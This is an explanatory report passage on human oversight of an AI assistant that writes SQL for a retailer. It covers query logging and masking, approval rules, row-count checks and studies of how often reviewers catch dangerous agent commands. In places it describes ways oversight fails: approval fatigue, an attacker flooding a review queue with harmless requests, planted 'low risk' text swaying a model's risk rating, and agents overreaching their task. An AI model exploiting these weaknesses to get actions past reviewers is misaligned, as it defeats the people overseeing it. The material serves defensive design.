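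Rebuilding has other limits. The system examines each query in isolation, so it would not connect the two salary averages. Some queries may return different rows when they are run again, such as a request for any 20 customers with no sort order. A stored hash of the original result can confirm that the rebuilt one matches, provided the software puts the rows in a standard order before hashing. The history tables also keep old addresses and deleted customers, so if a customer has a legal right to have her data erased, the retailer has to consider the history as well as the live table.

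### Personal data in the question and the SQL

Leaving the result out of the log does not make the log anonymous. Suppose a hospital employee asks an assistant when Maria Lopez, an invented patient, tested positive for HIV. The SQL might be:

```sql
SELECT test_date FROM tests
WHERE patient_name = 'Maria Lopez'
  AND test = 'HIV' AND outcome = 'positive';
```

If the log holds this text and a result size of 1 row, anyone who reads the log learns her diagnosis. The original question is just as revealing, and so is the assistant's answer if the log keeps it.

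Masking, or blanking out values before storage, would turn the first condition into `patient_name = ?`. OpenTelemetry exempts queries that already use placeholders, on the assumption that their programmers will pass sensitive values separately. That is reasonable for careful programmers, but a model may use a placeholder for the test and still write the patient's name into the query text.

AWS favours removing personal data before storage because afterwards "every downstream access becomes a data protection concern". But removing it makes misuse harder to investigate. With the names masked, 300 searches for 300 patients look the same as 300 searches for an employee's former wife. The two salary queries would still differ in structure, but nobody could tell whom the second one left out. Agrawal and colleagues' method would also stop working, because the system can't rerun a query whose conditions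 are missing.

A compromise is to replace each name with a code calculated by a keyed hash. A patient named Maria Lopez then gets the same code every time, so a reviewer can see, without learning who she is, that one employee searched for her 40 times. If she complains, someone who holds the key can calculate her code and find every search for it. The method works for names and account numbers, but not for date ranges, which lose their meaning when coded, or for typed questions, where "Maria", "Ms Lopez" and a misspelling would produce three codes.

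Masking software also misses some sensitive data. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) treats logs as a second route for leaks and recommends continuously measuring how much of their sensitive data is masked. It also recommends comparing the answers users see with the system's unmasked internal output to find answers where masking failed. The application can make this comparison when it delivers each answer, without storing the unmasked version.

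### How much to keep

Keeping more of the result helps investigators, who seldom know in advance which details will matter and can't add missing evidence later. Thin records can also leave an innocent employee under suspicion, as with Copilot's missing file names. But a detailed log gathers in one place the data people found interesting enough to ask about, along with who asked. An intruder who can't reach the database may still reach the log, and the retailer has to protect and eventually delete every extra copy.

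These arguments don't apply equally to every field. The exact question and SQL are worth keeping in a restricted log, because without them nobody can rerun a query or recognise a pair of overlapping averages. A masked copy is enough for everyday monitoring. Counts, column names and a keyed hash add little risk and should be logged with every query. Storing full results is harder to justify where the retailer keeps a history of the table. The main exception is a file that leaves the company, such as a customer list emailed to a delivery firm. If the recipient later disputes what it received, a stored copy settles the question, whereas a rebuilt query shows only what the database would have returned.

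## Which queries should wait for a person's approval?

A query is high-impact if an error or misuse would be hard to undo or would expose sensitive data. A high-impact query should wait for approval if a reviewer could tell from the question and the SQL whether it should run. If no reviewer could tell, waiting would only add delay, so the oversight layer should limit or refuse the query instead. Software has to select the queries for review, because reviewers would save no time if they had to read every query to select them.

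### What software can check before a query runs

Seven criteria help separate high-impact queries from the rest. The table shows how the retailer could measure each one, and what it would find for the query that deletes accounts unused since 2019.

| Criterion | How software can measure it | The deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Type of statement, age of the last backup, effects outside the database | Staff can restore the rows from last night's copy |
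| Affected rows | An estimate or a count | 212 |
| Sensitive columns | Compare the query's columns with a list the retailer keeps | Names and addresses, since a deletion removes whole rows |
| People exposed | Count the different customers in the result | None |
| Destination | Look up where the application will send the result | The analyst and the model receive only a row count |
| Novelty | Compare the query with the user's past ones | She has never deleted customers before |
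| Doubt about meaning | Have the model ask, or compare several versions of the SQL | "Since 2019" has two readings |

Whether a change can be undone depends on more than the database. Suppose a manager asks the assistant to set a sofa's price to £400 and it sets it to £40. Staff can correct the price in seconds, but customers may already have placed orders. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), makes the same point about changes that lead to a contract or a sale.

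Whether a command reads or writes is a poor guide to what it discloses. IMDA's framework reproduces an example from CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent. CodeBuddy explains a database backup command in plain language and tells the user that it is read-only. That is true of the original database, but the command also copies all of it to a new file. CodeBuddy still asks for approval, because it does so by default for all commands of that kind.

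Where a query's results go also matters, for the same reason. A list of 1,284 names and addresses stays within the company when it's shown on the analyst's screen, but the retailer can't recall it once the assistant has emailed it to a delivery firm.

Novelty is a weaker signal that a query needs approval. IMDA suggests requiring approval when an agent does something atypical, such as opening a database outside its normal work. But an analyst who starts a new project also opens unfamiliar tables, and every query is new during the assistant's first month. The retailer could use novelty only to raise the risk level of queries that already touch sensitive data.

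It is best to clear up what a question means before asking anyone to approve the query. *HLR-SQL* (Eckmann, Urban and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can stop and ask the user when it meets an error or an ambiguous question. Asking raised accuracy from 33.5% to 53.0% on queries with five joins, but only from 60.0% to 64.2% on queries with two. These gains are probably optimistic, because a second language model with access to the correct SQL stood in for the user. Both models were GPT-4o mini, which is far behind current models.

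For the deletion, the assistant could prompt the analyst to specify whether to include accounts last used during 2019. She can answer in seconds, and no approver could answer for her. However, this only resolves ambiguities the model detects. Comparing several versions of the SQL, as Shetty suggests, may reveal others, but every version could contain the same misreading.

### Estimating how many rows a change will affect

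The retailer has four main ways to estimate the effect of a change before it happens. They differ in speed and accuracy, and one can itself cause damage.

The fastest method uses the query plan, which is the database's description of how it would run a statement. In PostgreSQL, putting EXPLAIN before a statement displays the plan, including an estimated number of rows, without running the statement. The estimate comes from statistics about a sample of the table, which may be out of date. It can also be wrong when two columns are related. Suppose 2% of the retailer's 2,000,000 customers live in Leeds and the same 2% have a Leeds postcode. A database that treats the two facts as independent will estimate 2% of 2% of the customers, or 800, when the true number is 40,000.

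Bytebase's *Risks Best Practice*, a tutorial for a tool that manages database changes, relies on such estimates. It also recommends listing critical tables by name in case the statistics are inaccurate. A gateway that uses EXPLAIN has to avoid the EXPLAIN ANALYZE variant, which runs the statement to time it and so would actually delete the rows if the statement were a DELETE.

In a dry run, the database checks a statement and reports on it without running it, but the report may not include what a reviewer needs. BigQuery, Google's database service for large-scale analysis, gives the number of bytes a query would process. A query that deletes accounts unused since 2019 and one that deletes accounts unused since last week would normally read the same table, so the byte count would not distinguish them.

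A count with the same filter is more precise:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM customers
WHERE last_used < '2019-01-01';        -- 212
```

The count can be slow on a large table. Alibaba Cloud's *SQL Console for relational databases*, part of the manual for its Data Management service (DMS), advises caution with rules that depend on affected rows because each one triggers a count. The result can also change while the query waits for approval, for example if a dormant customer logs in. The count also covers only one table. If the database automatically deletes a customer's returns along with the customer, removing 212 customers might also remove 900 returns.

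A correct row count doesn't show that the filter is correct, but one safeguard is to compare the count with the number the user expected. Alibaba Cloud's *SQL changes* describes an optional DMS rule that blocks a change if the user's stated row count differs from the software's. If the retailer's model had used the other reading of "since 2019", the count might have been 1,905, and the difference from the analyst's 212 would have stopped the deletion. The check fails if she got her 212 from the same assistant, which may have made the same mistake both times.

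The most realistic method is to perform the deletion inside a transaction and then undo it:

```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM customers
WHERE last_used < '2019-01-01';        -- reports 212 rows
ROLLBACK;
```

This trial runs the actual statement, along with any automatic actions the database attaches to it. The trial locks the affected rows until the rollback, so anyone else who tries to change them has to wait. If the WHERE line were missing, it would lock all 2,000,000 customer rows, possibly for minutes. A rollback also can't recall an email the database sent during the trial. In MySQL, another widely used database, commands such as TRUNCATE and DROP TABLE take effect permanently even inside a transaction. A trial's changes also become permanent if the model's SQL contains its own COMMIT, the instruction that makes changes final.

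The retailer could first check the query plan and refuse the statement if the estimated number of rows is far too large. Otherwise, it could run a count to give the approver the exact number. A trial run is safest on a recent copy of the database, where a lock or a permanent deletion harms nobody.

### Row limits in database tools

Alibaba Cloud and Bytebase both publish figures for how large a change can be before it needs extra control. In Alibaba Cloud's DMS console, where users enter SQL directly, a query returns at most 200 rows by default and a statement may change at most 2,000. An Alibaba Cloud tutorial for a development database sets these limits to 3,000 and 1,000 rows, respectively. The console rejects a change above the limit instead of sending it to an approver. It truncates query results above the limit, and users who need more rows can submit an export request.

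DMS also lets users submit a change as a ticket, which it can rate at one of four risk levels. Each level can have its own approval process. Alibaba Cloud's *Regular data change* shows how to rate every DELETE on a production database as high-risk, whatever its size.

In a tutorial, Bytebase recommends treating a change in production as high-risk if it affects more than 1,000 rows, and a structural change as high-risk if the table has more than 10 million rows. But the tutorial also rates every UPDATE and DELETE in production as high-risk, so the row limit makes no difference for those statements. The product has since changed, and Bytebase says its built-in risk level now depends only on the type of statement. In its notes for version 3.13.0, Bytebase tells customers to write their conditions directly into the approval rules, so a company that wants a row limit has to set it there.

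Neither tutorial gives evidence for its figures. All of these limits would miss the retailer's deletion of 212 rows, a one-row change to a supplier's bank details, and a series of deletions of 900 customers each. They would catch the missing WHERE line, which would affect 2,000,000 rows. Row limits work best as a ceiling above which the oversight layer refuses a change. The type of statement and the table should determine which smaller changes go to an approver.

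The tools also resolve conflicts between rules differently. DMS applies the highest risk level that any matching rule assigns. Bytebase checks its approval rules in order and applies the first match, according to *Custom Approval*. If an administrator at the retailer placed "no approval for the sales team" above "approval for all deletions", a deletion by the sales team would run without review. Applying the strictest matching rule is safer because adding a lenient rule can't accidentally override a strict one.

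### Requiring a second person

Some organisations don't let anyone access sensitive data alone, however small the request. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes Google's checks on the software that runs in its production systems. These checks help ensure that an employee acting alone can't access or affect user data, "directly or indirectly", without authorization and a justification. The limit applies whether the employee is malicious, has had their account stolen or was given access by mistake.

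An employee who can't open a table might otherwise read it indirectly by writing a program, so Google has to control the program too. The same concern applies to SQL generated by a model, which is also a program, although it takes seconds to write and may run only once.

Commercial products usually require multi-party approval for a narrower set of actions. Google Workspace's *Multi-party approval for sensitive actions* requires someone other than the requester to approve administrative changes, such as those to two-step sign-in. Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval* requires a second authorised person for protected operations. Its main example is an attacker who takes over one administrator's account and uses it to disable security checks or encryption keys. These actions are powerful but rare, so requiring a second person adds little work. At the retailer, changes to the assistant's own permissions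 or approval rules would also belong in this group.

### Checking a result before releasing it

A read doesn't change the data, so the gateway doesn't have to estimate the size of the result in advance. It can run the query under a read-only login, hold the result, and measure it before deciding what to do with it. OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on NHS patient records in England, has people review results at this stage, before they are released.

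Researchers on OpenSAFELY never see the raw records. They run their analysis inside the secure system, remove anything that might identify a patient, and then request the release of the results. OpenSAFELY's *Permitted outputs policy* allows the release of only totals and similar summaries, with small numbers removed. *Releasing research outputs from the Level 4 server* also limits file size and table length, and requires researchers to explain why they need each file.

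Two trained checkers then review the request, and both have to approve it. The Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) explains that each checker marks every file as approved, approved subject to a change, or rejected. Approving subject to a change is useful because many problems are easy to fix, for example by merging two small age groups. The retailer's reviewer could likewise approve a customer list on condition that the assistant leaves out the addresses.

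Part of the checkers' work is hard to automate. OpenSAFELY requires researchers to remove counts of 7 or less, which software can do. But its *Applying statistical disclosure control* gives an example in which one table shows that 8 people in an age group have heart disease, and another shows that 7 of them are men. Subtracting one count from the other reveals that exactly one is a woman. Hiding the 7 would prevent this, but the same subtraction can be done with larger totals, so a checker has to notice that the tables overlap.

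Most checks take less than 30 minutes, and most requests get an answer within seven days. Researchers can plan for that delay, but an analyst who needs September's returns for a meeting can't wait that long. The retailer could use this kind of review only for files that leave the company, and have the gateway apply fixed rules to answers that stay inside.

### Risk tiers for AI agents

Guidance for AI agents sorts their actions into tiers, mostly by how much harm they could do and how easily they can be reversed. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* proposes a baseline where reads run without approval and low-risk writes need one reviewer. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, sometimes from several people. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* has a middle tier called "notify", where a medium-risk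 action runs without approval and an operator is told about it. A query that corrects one customer's city might therefore need a reviewer under the first scheme but run immediately under the second.

Letting every database read run without approval is too permissive, as the Supabase demonstration showed. The retailer should divide reads by which columns they use and where the result goes.

AWS also advises against letting a language model set the risk level if that model has read the same untrusted text as the agent. At the retailer, a delivery note could contain the sentence "this is a routine query, low risk", and the model might rate the query as low risk because of it. The system should use fixed rules to set the level and to check any rating a model suggests.

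IMDA recommends approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and atypical behaviour, but doesn't prescribe tiers. It also suggests letting users add their own limits, such as a maximum purchase. Its framework includes a case study of Dayos, a company that uses an agent to handle internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad an error would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review the request.

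About 60% of the requests, such as password resets, run automatically, and a reviewer examines a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer has to approve the repair. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and new permissions. These shares come from one company's helpdesk, so they are weak evidence about database queries. The last group is still a useful example, because Dayos keeps the riskiest requests away from the agent instead of sending them to an approver.

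### Four possible decisions

Combining these criteria gives four outcomes. The table shows how they could work at the retailer.

| Decision | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The query changes nothing, returns no sensitive columns, and its result stays with approved recipients | Count Leeds customers with a September return |
| Allow with limits or masking | The user has a legitimate need, but the query returns more rows or columns than she needs | List those customers, with addresses blanked out and at most 200 rows |
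| Hold for approval | The query changes live data or sends personal data out of the company, and a person can judge whether it should | Delete 212 dormant accounts |
| Refuse | No user has a legitimate reason to run it through the assistant, or the gateway can't work out what it does | Delete every customer |

If a query matches several rows, the strictest decision applies. The Leeds count uses the records of 1,284 people, but it returns one number and no names, so it can run immediately. If the analyst narrowed the question to one street and the answer was 2, the gateway could replace the 2 with "fewer than 8", as a research platform would.

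Masking lets a query run while hiding values the user has no right to see, and DMS can mask sensitive columns. But a query's filter can still reveal those values. For example, a query for the addresses of patients with diabetes reveals their diagnosis even if the diagnosis column is masked. The gateway therefore also has to check the columns in the filter.

The deletion needs more steps. The assistant first asks the analyst which reading of "since 2019" she means. The gateway then counts the matching rows and compares the count with her figure of 212. If the numbers agree, the query waits for an approver, who sees the SQL, the question and the count. If the WHERE clause is missing, the gateway refuses the statement immediately, because asking a person to approve deleting every customer would only risk a mistaken approval.

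The retailer could also make the request less dangerous by having the assistant mark the 212 accounts as closed instead of deleting them. A scheduled job could then delete them 30 days later. Marking the accounts would still alter customer data, so it might still need approval, but an error would be easy to reverse during those 30 days.

### How much time approval takes

A larger company's assistant might run 10,000 queries a day, 30% of which read personal data. If a reviewer spent 2 minutes on each of those 3,000 queries before it ran, the reviews would take 100 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 12 people. If the company held only 20 high-impact queries a day for approval, reviewers could spend 5 minutes on each and finish in a total of 100 minutes.

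Requiring two approvers per query would double the smaller figure to 200 minutes. If the model instead made four attempts at each request and every attempt needed approval, the figure would rise to 400 minutes, so the company should hold for approval only the version that the assistant intends to run. The wait can also be much longer than the review itself. OpenSAFELY's checks take half an hour, but its turnaround is a week.

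Large numbers of approval requests can cause approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to what they approve. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. They still recommend that every agent ask for confirmation of sensitive actions where possible, but they place more emphasis on restricting what an agent can do, so that text from strangers can't trigger a harmful action.

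In their most restrictive design, the model only chooses from a list of prepared actions, which could include an SQL query with blanks for it to fill in. The retailer might prepare a query that closes accounts unused before a given date, accepts only dates at least five years ago, and stops at 500 accounts. The model could still supply the wrong date, but it couldn't omit the WHERE line. Google gives similar advice in a book on secure systems, recommending small functions with one purpose over open-ended interfaces. The drawback is that nobody can ask for an action that no programmer foresaw.

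Narrower permissions can remove most of the 3,000 daily reviews. Suppose 2,600 of those queries use personal data only to count or match customers. They could run on a version of the table that replaces names and addresses with codes. Another 385 are lookups of single customers by support staff, which could run without review under a limit on the number of rows returned. A person would then need to review only 20 queries, made up of the remaining 15, which request lists of names and addresses, and 5 that change live data. This breakdown is hypothetical, but a company could work out its own from a month of query records before it starts holding queries for approval.

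Approvers can also save time on repeated requests. If the marketing team sends the same mailing list to the same printer every Friday, an approver could authorise the export once for future weeks. AWS accepts such standing approvals if they cover a specific command or resource and the company can review and revoke them. It rejects approvals without these limits, such as one that covers every future export. High-risk actions should be ineligible for standing approval or need it renewed regularly. CodeBuddy can still ask for approval if a command resembles an approved one but contains something suspicious.

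### Who should approve

The person who asked the question is the obvious first choice to approve the query because she knows what she meant, but she may not understand SQL. Eckmann and colleagues sampled 1,446 of the questions their system asked and judged that people without SQL knowledge could answer 78.2% of them. Most of those questions were about how the data is structured, such as which column stores a film's genre, and many business users wouldn't know that either. The percentage is approximate because a language model sorted the questions.

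A requester also can't authorize her own use of other people's data. If an employee asks for a celebrity's address, confirming the query shows only that she wants the address. Bytebase therefore prevents people from approving their own changes unless an administrator allows it.

The data's owner is the person who runs the business activity that uses the data, such as the retailer's head of customer service. She would know that some dormant accounts still hold store credit, and she can decide whether marketing has a good reason to get a list of addresses. In Bytebase's examples, the owner of a project approves exports from a salary table. However, the head of customer service may not notice that the deletion will also remove 900 returns.

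A database administrator is more likely to notice this, and DMS sends changes to one by default. The administrator can read the SQL and judge whether a statement will lock a busy table, but probably can't tell whether the business still needs the accounts. IMDA advises that reviewers have expertise in the subject they are judging, which here means both the database and the business.

| Question to settle | Best person to decide |
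|---|---|
| Did the assistant understand the request? | The person who asked |
| Should this person receive these data, or should the company delete these records? | The data's owner |
| Will the SQL do what the request describes, and nothing else? | A database specialist |

For the dormant accounts, the analyst should confirm the date, and the head of customer service and a database administrator should both approve the deletion. Bytebase gives a similar example, in which production changes go to the project owner and then to an administrator. An export of addresses usually needs only the owner's approval, because the main risk is who receives the data. When two approvals are needed, the software must check that they come from different people. The sample code in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* rejects a second approval from the same user.

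Small companies may not have three suitable people. If the analyst also owns the data, a colleague who knows less about customer service can still check whether the SQL matches the request. A company where nobody can read SQL should rely on prepared queries and refuse other changes, because its approvers would have to trust the model's explanation.

Approvers are sometimes unavailable. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request passes to a second reviewer or the system blocks it, and IMDA recommends refusing an action when nobody can be reached. Refusing to delete the dormant accounts does no harm because the deletion can wait until Monday. A hospital might decide differently when a doctor needs an unfamiliar patient's allergy records at night. In that case, it is safer to allow the read, notify the person responsible for the data, and have that person review it the next morning.

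## Do human reviewers catch bad queries?

Approvers probably miss many bad queries, but the evidence is indirect. It comes from tests of people who write SQL with an AI assistant and people who approve coding agents' commands. An approver at the retailer does part of each job, because she reads SQL she didn't write and decides whether a machine may run it.

### People who could read the SQL

*Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025) tested whether people who know SQL get better answers with an AI assistant or by hand. Twenty data analysts and graduate students were given the same 12 questions from the BIRD benchmark. Ten used a commercial assistant built on GPT-4o, which showed them its SQL and let them edit it before running it. The other ten wrote their own queries in Snowflake's ordinary editor.

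People using the assistant took 31% less time per question, but only 46% of their answers were correct, compared with 64% for people working by hand. The sample was small, and the gap may be due to chance. If both methods were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 8% of such experiments (p = 0.08). The assistant also timed out on 11 of one participant's 12 questions, and excluding that person narrows the gap to 50% against 64%. The study doesn't establish that an assistant makes people less accurate, but people who could read the SQL and had it in front of them still submitted a wrong answer about half the time.

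Most of the wrong answers came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result (34 of 65 in the assistant group and 26 of 43 in the other group). When asked how many authors are named Adam, four of the ten assistant users submitted a query that looked for "Adam" anywhere in the name. It also counted Douglas Adams and others with that surname, so it returned 39 instead of 21. The Leeds count without its DISTINCT would fail in the same way.

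The participants' confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Eleven of them left usable recordings of their spoken thoughts. Of the 23 tasks in which the assistant's users said something positive, such as that the query looked right, they got 10 wrong. In the group working by hand, positive remarks made no difference to accuracy. If the retailer's analyst says that her query looks fine, the approver should treat that as weak evidence.

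Both groups received hints that named the right columns, which real users don't get. Pay was fixed, so careful checking earned nothing extra. A newer model than GPT-4o would probably write fewer wrong queries, but people wouldn't necessarily catch a larger share of the remaining errors. They might catch a smaller share if errors became so rare that nobody expected one.

### Do explanations help people find errors?

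A plain-language explanation might help an approver who reads SQL slowly or not at all. Two earlier studies tested this and got different results.

Ning, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, asked 26 people to repair SQL queries that AI models had got wrong. Participants correctly repaired 55% of the queries without help, 56% with a step-by-step explanation, 60% with a diagram of the query and 53% with a chatbot that asked questions. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.82). Most participants nevertheless said that the step-by-step explanation helped them identify errors, though half said it didn't help them repair the errors.

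The type of error mattered more than the tool. Participants fixed 61% of wrong values, such as a wrong city, but only 48% of faulty joins between tables. They repaired 73% of the easy queries and 30% of the hard ones. An approver is therefore more likely to notice a wrong city than a join on the wrong column. A long query with several joins is poorly suited to hurried approval.

The results for *SQLucid* (2024) were better. This tool turns a query into numbered steps in plain English, highlights the matching database columns, and shows the intermediate result of any step the user clicks. If a step is wrong, the user rewrites the English and the tool changes the SQL. Thirty university students used SQLucid and two other tools. Each tool's first query was right about half the time. By the end, 85% of the tasks participants completed with SQLucid were correct, compared with 67% and 56% for the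 other two.

A follow-up study with eight people removed features one at a time. Accuracy was 81.6% with only the written explanation and 84.3% with the intermediate results and highlighting added. The written explanation may therefore account for most of the benefit, but eight people are too few to be sure, and none of them worked without an explanation.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Ning and colleagues measured whether people could repair a query, while SQLucid made the repair easier. An approver doesn't have to repair a query, because she can reject it as soon as she sees that it is wrong. Neither study directly measured how often people reject bad queries and accept good ones. SQLucid's users rated their confidence in their results at 6.4 out of 7 on average, although 15% of their completed tasks were wrong.

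### People who approve an agent's commands

A much larger test of approval itself comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can show the user a permission prompt, which asks whether the agent may run a particular command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the agent in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command would never run.

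The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. An AI classifier that judges whether actions are safe blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, in which people review less carefully as they see more prompts, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

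In ordinary use, people reject only 3% of Claude Code's requests to run a single command, but 39% of the plans it presents before starting a task. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so the 3% doesn't prove carelessness. Users may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch. Still, people evidently engage with plans, so the retailer could ask its head of customer service to approve "close the dormant accounts" as one task, together with its final query.

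Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions in which users approved each action, compared with 2.4% of those that relied on the classifier. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

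The experiment has limits too. Anthropic published it in the announcement that made the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were working on somebody else's project in a test environment, where a mistake had no consequences for them, while the head of customer service would have to explain the loss of real customer records. They reviewed shell commands, which control a computer's files and programs, and people may find SQL easier or harder to judge. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and deleting rows from a live customer table is close to that description.

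*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment from outside Anthropic, found much better performance. Participants reviewed actions by an agent that went beyond its task. Prompts showed the group that relied on human approval 238 of these overreaching actions, and the group approved 96 (40.3%), so it stopped about 60%. These participants saw an average of seven such actions each, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command, and someone who has just caught one bad request has reason to look harder at the next. Because the two catch rates are so far apart, at 13.6% and 60%, the retailer can't assume that its own reviewers would match either one.

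The same experiment gives reason for caution about letting users write their own approval rules. Participants who wrote rules approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were still asked to review. That figure comes from an exploratory analysis, and their rules had already determined which actions they saw, so it doesn't show that writing rules made them careless. But in a check on the first 94 participants, user-written rules and those users' approvals together blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than human approval did.

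Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time. Many users also switch prompts off: according to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's users have either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. An approval screen at the retailer shouldn't offer a "don't ask again" button for high-impact queries.

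Even an attentive reviewer needs to know what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. In 80 of them, the user had allowed actions to run without approval. In 31, the prompt displayed a command but not its effect. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains. Similarly, a SELECT that calls a stored function doesn't show what the function does. Public reports overrepresent dramatic failures, so these counts don't show how common each problem is.

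### When more approvals don't mean less care

Suppose the retailer's approvers accept 70% of held queries in January and 80% in June. They may have stopped reading the requests, or the assistant may have improved. The same ambiguity arises in *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The study covered 11,429 reviews over seven months. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%.

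The researchers could rule out some explanations. The submissions didn't get smaller over time. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that reviewers were inspecting less. The median time for a review to arrive rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably more because of a longer queue than slower reading.

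The researchers favour habituation as the explanation, meaning that people stop examining what has usually been fine. They acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality and that the agents received updates during the period. If the code improved, even a perfectly careful reviewer would approve more of it and write fewer comments, because there would be less to criticise. The drop in comments is therefore weaker evidence for habituation over better code than the researchers suggest.

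The retailer can separate them by planting test queries, as Anthropic did. Every few days, the oversight layer would send an approver a request with a known fault, such as a deletion with the wrong year, and record whether she stopped it. The software must prevent the test query from running even if she approves it. If approvers stopped 40 of 50 test queries, the catch rate would be 80%, with a plausible range of about 67% to 89%. The retailer should tell its approvers that such tests exist, which may also keep them more alert.

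### How more requests can make approval less safe

If attention declines with every request, sending more queries to a reviewer can let more bad ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. The model gives the probability *r* that a reviewer catches a dangerous action when it is request number *ℓ* in her queue:

```text
r(ℓ) = max( r_min , 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C) )

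with slope = 0.02 and r_min = 0.2
```

*C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests she can review before she starts to miss dangerous actions. Each request beyond *C* lowers her chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, she is certain to catch a dangerous action at request 25, but has a 60% chance at request 45 and a 20% chance from request 65 onward.

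Turan applied the formula to 125 hand-labeled coding actions, many of them deliberately difficult. An AI model scored the risk of each action, and the simulation varied the threshold for sending actions to the reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she receives everything |
|---|---|---|---|
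| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, sending everything was worse than sending about two-thirds. Under the formula, whether sending fewer requests is safer depends on how reliably the rules select the bad ones. Suppose the retailer sends 125 requests a day to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, and one of them, at a random place in the queue, is bad. Her average reliability is 100% over the first 25 requests, 59% over the next 40 and 20% over the last 60, so she has about a 48% chance of stopping the bad one. If the rules held only 25 requests, she would stop the bad one whenever the rules selected it. Holding only 25 is therefore safer if the rules would select the bad request more than about 48% of the time, and sending all 125 is safer if they would select it less often.

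An attacker could exploit the same decline by filling the queue with harmless requests. In the simulation, a system that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let a malicious action through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. A system that sent 26% of routine actions to the reviewer stopped the attack until the attacker had submitted about 100 harmless ones. The retailer could limit how many held requests each user may submit in a day.

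All of this follows from a curve that Turan assumed and did not fit to real people. Assuming that a fresh reviewer is perfect is also generous, because Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands they saw early in a session. If the retailer's approvers missed that many from the start, a shorter queue would help only a little, and the retailer would do better to restrict what the assistant can do.

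Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions in three roles. It rated 45 of them safe in the cautious role and 87 in the pragmatic role. Real people might agree more or less than these simulated reviewers, but the retailer should give its approvers written criteria, such as never deleting an account that holds store credit, because otherwise the outcome may depend on who is working that day.

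### What an approval request should show

These findings suggest six items for an approval request, alongside the exact SQL. The request for the dormant accounts could look like this, with invented details:

```text
QUESTION        "Delete accounts unused since 2019."
                Analyst's clarification: last used before
                1 January 2019

IN PLAIN WORDS  Permanently delete every customer whose last use
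                was before 1 January 2019.

SQL             DELETE FROM customers
                WHERE last_used < '2019-01-01';

EFFECT          212 of 2,000,000 customers deleted
                900 returns deleted with them

SAMPLE ROWS     customer   last used      store credit   result
                10442      28 Dec 2018    £0             deleted
                20817      14 Nov 2018    £35            deleted
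                31090      3 Jan 2019     £0             kept
                10 of the 212 customers hold store credit

HELD BECAUSE    Rule delete-02: any deletion from the customer
                table needs approval

HOW TO UNDO     Restore the rows from last night's copy
                (about two hours)
```

An approver who sees only the query about authors cannot tell whether "contains Adam" is right. She needs the question in the analyst's original words, because a summary by the model could repeat the model's misunderstanding.

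The plain restatement should come from the SQL for the same reason. SQLucid uses fixed rules to translate each part of the query, so its explanations can't describe a filter that isn't there. A language model asked to explain the query might write "counts authors named Adam". A rule-based translation would be closer to "counts authors whose name contains 'Adam' anywhere", which gives the approver a chance to notice that the query would also count Douglas Adams.

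A reviewer can see the effect of a command from the number of rows it would affect. That number should include rows in other tables, because the 900 returns don't appear in the SQL. For a query that reads data, the equivalent is the number of people in the result and where the result will go.

Sample rows reveal problems that don't show in a correct description of the query. In a separate trial of SQLucid, a query searched for citizens of "French", but the database stored the country as "France". The explanation would have looked reasonable, but one row from the table would have shown the mistake.

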